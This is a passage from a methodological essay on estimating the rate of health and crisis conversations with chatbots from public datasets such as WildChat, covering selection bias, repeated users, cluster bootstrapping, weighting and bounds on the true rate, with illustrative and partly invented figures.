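Counting messages instead of conversations makes almost no difference, because HealthChat-11K has about 2.3 user messages per conversation, the same as the two full datasets combined. But comparing conversations with *users* would be a serious mistake. One in four ChatGPT users asks about health care each week, so the gap would appear to be 45-fold.

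Finally, applying the 33% growth in health's share of the donated ChatGPT histories to the older public data gives 3.0%.

| Step | Health share | OpenAI's 5% is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| HealthChat-11K as a share of two million | 0.55% | 9.1 |
| Filtering: use the 1.2 million conversations searched | 0.9% | 5.5 |
| Definition: restore half of the later removals | 2.0% | 2.5 |
| Definition: add academic health questions | 2.3% | 2.2 |
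| Unit: convert conversations to messages | 2.3% | 2.2 |
| Date: adjust for growth in health use | 3.0% | 1.7 |

If selection bias caused all of the remaining gap, health conversations would have a selection ratio of about 0.6. But this result depends heavily on the guess that half of the removed conversations belong in the count. The remaining factor is 3.6 if none of them belong and 1.1, which is almost no gap, if all of them do. Classifier errors on either side of the comparison and OpenAI's definition of "healthcare" could also account for some of the gap.

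The comparison therefore can't show whether the public datasets have slightly too few health conversations or far too few, and it is even less informative about emergencies.

### How far to trust the company figures

The companies have an interest in how these numbers look. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024. He argues that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them, including information suggesting that mental health problems are under control. Raicu points out that OpenAI used the subtitle of its crisis post to announce that ChatGPT now gives 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses.

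OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over how ChatGPT had treated people in distress, which gave it a reason to prefer low crisis rates. It had a reason to prefer high figures for health care, because *AI as a Healthcare Ally* proposes changes to the regulation of medical AI, and heavy use of ChatGPT strengthens the case for them. These incentives do not show that the figures are wrong, and a rate that implies more than a million suicidal users a week is bad publicity, but they are a reason to ask for the methods.

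Some of the health figures are less impressive than they sound. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If clinics open only on weekdays, 73% of the week falls outside those hours, so people who wrote at a constant rate day and night would produce about the same share.

The same report says that the 5% amounts to "billions of messages each week". But the title of UNU's summary of ChatGPT use in mid-2025 gives a total of more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and 5% of that would be about 900 million a week. Traffic may have more than doubled by January 2026, or one of the totals may include ChatGPT's replies. Outsiders don't have the logs they would need to check.

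Privacy is the main reason companies give for not sharing conversations, and it is a good reason because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Microsoft's researchers worked from automatic summaries and never read the conversations in their main sample. Anthropic used Clio, a tool that groups conversations and reports only overall patterns. OpenAI uses software to label messages for its regular statistics and adds random noise to the totals.

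These precautions make rare events harder to count accurately, because they are meant to avoid having people read the flagged conversations and remove false alarms. Small samples also add uncertainty. OpenAI's regular statistics use 100,000 messages a month. If 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, the sample would contain about 50 of them. Even with a perfect classifier, sampling error means that a count of 50 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.037% to 0.066%.

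The crisis figures came without a full definition, the classifier's instructions or its error rates, all of which could be published without revealing anyone's conversations. OpenAI has published the instructions for its general topic classifier, and Anthropic has released its definitions, instructions and validation results for affective conversations.

Even accurate figures would describe only one product's users. Anthropic warns that its results may not apply to other platforms, particularly those built for role-play, medical advice or therapy. It also trains Claude not to present itself as human, which may put off people looking for a companion. WildChat's emergency rate might differ from ChatGPT's but still be close to Claude's or Copilot's.

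### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would run the same classifier on WildChat and on production traffic, using the same definition of an emergency and the same unit of counting. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for emergencies, but two studies come fairly close for broader topics.

Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini label conversations from WildChat and Bing Copilot with the same instructions. Conversations about health were less common in WildChat than in Bing Copilot at every level of activity.

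| Days on which the user was active | Bing Copilot | WildChat | WildChat divided by Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 6.5% | 4.7% | 0.72 |
| 11–25 | 7.6% | 4.2% | 0.55 |
| 26 or more | 8.0% | 5.8% | 0.73 |

This is better evidence than the comparison with HealthChat-11K because neither the definition nor the classifier changes between columns. The gap still isn't purely selection bias, because the Copilot data come only from the English-language interface and the WildChat data come from the filtered release. Hicke and Tomlinson have published their code and WildChat labels, but the Copilot conversations are private, so other researchers can recheck only the WildChat half of the comparison.

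Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's published instructions to classify Australian conversations from WildChat. Practical guidance, the category that includes health, made up 14.7% of these conversations, compared with 28.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide. The category is defined the same way in both figures, but the units and the countries covered differ, and the team warns against treating the result as a controlled comparison.

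The same classifier can have different error rates on different sources, because some contain more text that it is likely to misclassify. Games and role-play make up only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, according to UNU, while WildChat contains a lot of fiction. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 messages on both services come from people in crisis and that the classifier finds 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 2 in 10,000 ordinary messages on ChatGPT and 8 in 10,000 on WildChat, the reported rates will be about 6 per 10,000 for ChatGPT and 12 per 10,000 for WildChat.

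People therefore need to check the labels on both sources, because a label that looks reasonable can be wrong most of the time. For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), one author read about 50 conversations per country and found that only 35% of those the classifier had labeled as expressing something, such as a feeling, belonged in that category. The classifier was much better at recognizing requests for information and tasks.

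OpenAI has already run its general classifiers on messages from both WildChat and ChatGPT, and Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that they sorted both accurately. But Chatterji and colleagues used only 149 WildChat conversations for this check, far too few to test a classifier for emergencies.

OpenAI could compare WildChat with ChatGPT traffic by running its crisis classifier on every user message in the full version of WildChat and publishing the results beside a ChatGPT rate from the same classifier. Reviewers would then check a sample of flagged and unflagged messages from each source, with OpenAI's own staff handling the private ones. The two sets of messages would still come from different dates unless OpenAI had kept suitable ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. But outsiders could see what the classifier counts as a crisis, and OpenAI wouldn't have to release any private conversations.

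## Correcting the estimate and stating its uncertainty

Until a company publishes such a comparison, outsiders have to correct the errors they can and state how large the remaining error could be. They can use the WildChat data to account for chance, repeat users, and some differences in where people were and what they asked. The data doesn't show whether people in an emergency were more or less likely than others to use the site, so the estimate should be a range.

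### Why repeated users widen the interval

Suppose a search of the original full WildChat release confirms 520 emergencies among its 1,039,785 conversations, or 5.0 per 10,000. The usual 95% interval, 4.6 to 5.4, is calculated as if each conversation came from a different person. But one person might have written 100 of the 520, and the count would have been about a fifth lower if that person had not used the site.

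Statisticians describe this problem with the design effect, the factor by which repeated data from the same people increase an estimate's variance. If everyone contributed *m* conversations, it would be

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*.

*ICC* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike one person's conversations are. Textbooks often write it as ρ, but that letter has another use below. For a rare event such as an emergency, the ICC is roughly the chance that, if one of a person's conversations is an emergency, another of that person's conversations picked at random is too. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives this formula and reports that most values in practice are between 0 and 0.20. *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* cites simulations in which the ICC depended on how common the event was, so an ICC for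 homework questions might not apply to emergencies.

WildChat averages about five conversations per address. With an *ICC* of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.4, and the interval would widen only to 4.5 to 5.5. But the formula assumes that everyone contributed equally. When they didn't, the version in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* is better:

design effect = 1 + [(*CV*² + 1) × *m̄* − 1] × *ICC*.

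Here *m̄* is the average number of conversations per person, and *CV* is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average. The product (*CV*² + 1) × *m̄* is the average number of conversations written by the person behind a randomly chosen conversation. About 200 heavy fiction writers produced at least 156,000 of WildChat's conversations, or 780 each, which alone brings the product to about 120. With the same *ICC* of 0.1, the design effect is then 13, and the interval is 3.5 to 6.5.

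Kireyev found that repeated users increased the standard error even more in real data. One part of the refusal study used 29,936 WildChat conversations from 10,130 addresses, about three per address. When the conversations were treated as independent, refusals appeared to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to write again, with an interval of 6.0 to 10.3. Allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large and widened the interval to −5.9 to 22.2, so the apparent effect could easily have been chance. If each address had supplied exactly three conversations, the equal-size formula would have raised the standard error by a factor of at most 1.7.

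### Resampling by address

In WildChat, researchers can avoid guessing the *ICC* by resampling whole addresses, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. List every hashed IP address with its number of conversations and its number of emergencies, including the addresses with none.
2. Draw 204,736 addresses from this list at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some addresses will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
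3. Add up the emergencies and the conversations, counting an address twice if it came up twice, and divide.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

If 420 people wrote one emergency conversation each and one person wrote the other 100, that person would be missing from about 37% of the draws and would appear at least twice in 26%. The interval would be about 3.7 to 7.2 per 10,000, four times as wide as the usual interval. If the count includes a correction for emergencies that the search missed, each draw should also vary that correction, because it may be the less certain part of the estimate.

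This interval is still too narrow if some people used several addresses. Zhao and colleagues found that browser details rarely change because they depend on the device, so researchers can repeat the calculation after merging addresses that share a state and browser details. This will also merge some strangers, since owners of the same phone model may have identical details. Comparing the two intervals shows how much merging affects the result.

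LMSYS-Chat-1M has no addresses, so Kireyev grouped nearly identical first messages instead. This probably catches only some of the repetition. In the WildChat example above, grouping by message gave an interval of 0.3 to 16.0, narrower than grouping by address. As a rough solution, if resampling by address makes WildChat's interval four times as wide, the LMSYS interval could be widened by the same factor, with a note that this is an assumption.

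A rate per address mostly avoids the problem, because each address counts once however many conversations it supplied. If the search finds no emergencies, resampling is useless because every resample will also contain none, but the rule of three still gives an upper limit.

### Weighting

Weighting corrects for groups that make up too much or too little of a dataset. The simplest kind, post-stratification, divides the data into groups, calculates the rate in each and averages those rates, weighting each by its group's share of the target population.

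The next table uses the shares of work-related conversations in American WildChat and on ChatGPT worldwide. The emergency rates are invented.

| Conversations | Share of WildChat | Share of ChatGPT | Emergencies per 10,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work or study | 51.0% | 37.3% | 1 | 0.73 |
| Other | 49.0% | 62.7% | 9 | 1.28 |

Without weighting, the rate is 0.510 × 1 + 0.490 × 9, or 4.9 per 10,000. With ChatGPT's shares, it is 0.373 × 1 + 0.627 × 9, or 6.0. The weight in the last column is a group's share of ChatGPT divided by its share of WildChat.

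Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result. It weights each conversation by one divided by its chance of entering the dataset. In this example, work conversations were 1.75 times as likely to enter as the others, so each of the others gets 1.75 times as much weight. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017) notes that this method gives a consistent estimate if the probabilities are known. Nobody knows them for WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, so researchers would have to estimate them by comparing the dataset with a sample of the target population. Meng warns that a small error in a very low probability can produce an enormous weight.

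Weights also make an estimate less precise. *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand* gives a rule from the statistician Leslie Kish that unequal weights multiply the variance by about 1 + *CV*², where *CV* here is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. In the work example, this factor is only 1.08. But if a country supplied 1% of WildChat and 15% of the target population, each of its conversations would get a weight of 15, so five emergency messages from that country would count as 75, and the variance would roughly triple.

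The choice of target population can affect an estimate more than the choice of method. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of people who use AI assistants, compared several sets of weights. Those matched to AI users gave similar results. Weights matched to the general population moved the estimates by 3.6 percentage points on average and cut ChatGPT's share as the main assistant from 58% to 52%. They also reduced the survey's precision to that of a sample of about 620 people. An estimate about ChatGPT should likewise be weighted to match ChatGPT's users, not all adults.

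### The assumption behind the weights

Weighting works only if, within each group, the people in the dataset resemble those outside it. For the table above, this requires that someone with a personal emergency was as likely to end up in WildChat as someone with another personal question.

This is probably false for people in crisis, and WildChat has no data on age, health or motive that could correct for it. Within a state, a 70-year-old with heart disease gets the same weight as a healthy student, and someone who came to try GPT-4 gets the same weight as someone who was afraid to use an account.

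Suppose emergency conversations in both groups were half as likely as others to enter WildChat. The true rates would then be 2 and 18 per 10,000, and ChatGPT's overall rate would be 12.0. Weighting raises the estimate from 4.9 to 6.0, which is still only half the true rate.

Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If anonymity had made emergency conversations twice as likely as others to enter the dataset, the true rates would be 0.5 and 4.5, and ChatGPT's overall rate would be 3.0. The unweighted 4.9 would then be closer to the true rate than the weighted 6.0.

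Statisticians call this kind of selection non-ignorable, which *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) defines as selection that depends on the missing values themselves. Even elaborate models need outside information to correct for it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tested corrections for a similar problem, in which only some chatbot users rate the answers they get. The correction worked only when the researchers supplied some knowledge of how likely people were to respond, and even then its estimates were 4 to 13 percentage points from the truth. An error of that size may be acceptable when estimating the share of good answers, but it is far too large when estimating a share of 0.05%.

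### How much a small bias costs

Meng's identity shows how far selection can move an estimate:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ.

The error is the rate in the dataset minus the true rate, and *f* is the share of the population in the dataset. σ is the standard deviation of the trait. For a yes-or-no trait that a share *p* of people have, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)). ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the dataset and having the trait, which Meng calls the data defect correlation.

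The identity follows from algebra and holds however people were selected. Each person has an *R* of 1 if they are in the dataset and 0 if not, and a *G* of 1 if they had an emergency and 0 if not. The rate in the dataset is the average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*, the average of *R*. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. That covariance equals ρ times the standard deviations of *G* and *R*, which are σ and √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing by *f* gives the formula.

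As an illustration, take WildChat's 204,736 addresses as users drawn from a population of 100 million, so *f* is about 0.2%. Let the true rate be 0.15%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users for whom OpenAI reported explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Then σ is 0.0387 and √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 22.1. If ρ is 0.001, the error is

0.001 × 22.1 × 0.0387 = 0.00085,

or 0.085 percentage points. This is more than half of the true rate, and the dataset would show about 0.235%. The error is also ten times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, so the usual interval would miss the truth completely.

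Meng also calculates the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate, which is *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²), or about 2,050 people here. A random sample of that size would contain about three people with the trait, which few researchers would consider enough to publish a rate.

Correlations with a rare trait are always tiny when the dataset covers little of the population, so a correlation of 0.001 may not be negligible. In this example, ρ would be only −0.0018 even if *everyone* in crisis had stayed away. The selection ratio is easier to judge. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) gives a formula that connects this ratio to ρ, and the following table applies it to the example.

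| Selection ratio | Rate in the dataset (true rate 0.15%) | ρ | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | −0.0014 | 1,040 |
| 0.5 | 0.075% | −0.0009 | 2,670 |
| 1.57 | 0.235% | 0.0010 | 2,050 |
| 2 | 0.30% | 0.0018 | 670 |
| 5 | 0.75% | 0.0070 | 42 |

For a rare trait, the equivalent random sample size is about 1 / (*p* × (*r* − 1)²), where *r* is the selection ratio. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so if the ratio stayed at 2, a dataset ten times as large as WildChat would still be equivalent to a random sample of about 670 users.

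Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because it includes only people who were selected. Meng could estimate it for Trump voters only because the election later revealed the true result. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeated the exercise for the 2024 election and found that selection cut the poll's effective sample size by more than 99% in the biggest states. No equivalent event reveals how often emergencies reach chatbots. Borrowing a value of ρ from politics doesn't work either, because Meng's estimate for Trump voters was about −0.005, and ρ can't go below −0.0018 in the example above.

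In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend a large COVID-19 survey against an analysis based on ρ. They argue that the measure suits only one goal, estimating a level in a population, and that it leaves out measurement error. A biased dataset could still show whether emergencies were increasing if the bias stayed the same, though WildChat's changing audience makes that doubtful. And if reviewers mistake stories for emergencies, ρ calculated from their count will mix up selection with misclassification. Meng likewise limits the identity to cases where the recorded values can be trusted. The identity shows how little a large dataset protects against selection bias, but it can't supply the missing correction.

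### Putting bounds on the true rate

Since the selection ratio is unknown, the best approach is to choose a plausible range for it and calculate the true rate at each end. For rare events,

true rate ≈ observed rate / selection ratio.

If WildChat shows 5 emergencies per 10,000 conversations and the ratio is between 0.2 and 5, the true rate is between 5/5 and 5/0.2, or 1 to 25 per 10,000. Sampling error widens this range. Using the resampled interval of 3.7 to 7.2 gives 3.7/5 to 7.2/0.2, or about 0.7 to 36 per 10,000.

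Without any assumption about selection, the range would be too wide to be useful. In the example of 100 million users, if 0.15% of the people in the dataset had an emergency, the true share could be anything from 0.0003% to 99.8%, depending on how many of the other users had one. The range therefore depends mostly on the limits set on the ratio, and is unreliable if those limits are poorly chosen.

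*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) illustrates this with a population of six. The researcher sees three values, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and knows only that the others are between 0 and 1. The average of all six must then be between 0.05 and 0.55, and the true average is 0.417. A researcher who assumed that the average of the three missing values was within 0.2 of the average of the visible ones would get a narrower range, 0.05 to 0.20, that excludes the true average.

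### Defending a range

A range from 0.2 to 5 is a reasonable starting point when even the direction of the bias is unknown, as it is for suicidal crises. For other emergencies, it is better to build the range from separate causes of bias, as the next table does for medical emergencies.

| Cause | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 0.5 | 1 | Health conversations were 0.55 to 0.73 times as common in WildChat as in Bing Copilot |
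| Consent notice | 0.6 | 1 | A guess, since nobody recorded who left |
| Shorter conversations | 0.4 | 1 | 2.6 turns in WildChat and 6.0 in donated ChatGPT histories |
| All three | 0.12 | 1 | The product of the rows above |

If WildChat showed 2 medical emergencies per 10,000 conversations, the true rate would be 2 to 17 per 10,000. The low end of the ratio, which produces the 17, is probably too pessimistic because it requires all three causes to be at their worst. The causes also overlap, since the health comparison may already reflect people who left when they saw the notice. If free access attracted many sick people without a doctor, the upper limits should be above 1, and the bottom of the range would fall below 2.

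Researchers should write down the limits and their reasons for them before seeing the count, and ideally ask someone who expects a different answer to suggest limits too. Known facts about the target population, such as a response rate or average age, can narrow the range. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that discards any pattern of selection that contradicts such facts. A company could help a great deal by publishing its users' ages alongside their topics, but researchers could use them this way only if WildChat included ages too. Researchers can also use a company's own crisis rate as a rough check if its definition and unit match theirs.

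Readers can also test a claimed rate by working out the selection ratio it implies. If someone claims that 1% of ChatGPT conversations are emergencies, and the rate in WildChat is 0.05%, the selection ratio would have to be about 0.05. Readers can judge whether that ratio is believable without accepting anyone else's range for it.

### Are wide bounds useless?

A range of 1 to 25 emergencies per 10,000 conversations is too wide for some decisions. A chatbot service with 10 million conversations a day would have between 1,000 and 25,000 emergencies, and a manager could not use that estimate to decide how large a crisis team to hire.

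But the same range rules out the claim that such a service almost never sees an emergency, and the claim that 1 in 100 conversations is one. The range is also enough to make a decision when both ends lead to the same answer. If the low end, 500 emergencies a day, would justify a crisis filter, the company should build one. Tudball and colleagues used only a few facts about the British population to get informative bounds from UK Biobank, a health study whose volunteers differ greatly from that population. If the range is too wide to decide, the company needs better data, because a narrower interval that ignores selection would leave out the uncertainty that selection causes.

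### Reporting the result

A reader should be able to recalculate the range with different assumptions. That requires the following details:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Data | Exact file name, number of rows, dates covered and download date |
| Target | The service, users and period that the estimate is about |
| Definition and unit | What counts as an emergency, and whether the rate is per message, conversation or user |
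| Counts | Emergencies, conversations and addresses, plus the most emergencies from one address |
| Unclear cases | How many there were, and the rate with and without them |
| Search | How reviewers checked the results, and how many emergencies the search may have missed |
| Sampling error | The interval, and whether it allows for repeated users |
| Weights | The groups, the source of the target shares, and the unweighted rate |
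| Selection | The range of selection ratios, with a reason for each limit |
| Result | The range after combining sampling error and selection |

Anyone reporting an "effective sample size" should specify whether it follows Kish's definition or Meng's. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that Kish's accounts only for unequal weights, while Meng's also accounts for selection bias. A study could have an effective sample size of 900,000 by Kish's definition and 670 by Meng's.

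This sentence is too strong: "An analysis of more than a million real conversations shows that 0.050% of chatbot conversations are emergencies (95% interval 0.046% to 0.054%)." It applies one website's rate to all chatbots, and its interval assumes that nobody wrote twice and that people in crisis were as likely as anyone else to use the site.

A sound version, with the same invented count, would be: "We confirmed 520 emergencies among the 1,039,785 conversations in the full WildChat-1M, or 5.0 per 10,000 (95% interval 3.7 to 7.2, resampling by IP address). If emergency conversations were between one-fifth and five times as likely as others to enter the dataset, the rate on ChatGPT in the same period was between about 0.7 and 36 per 10,000."
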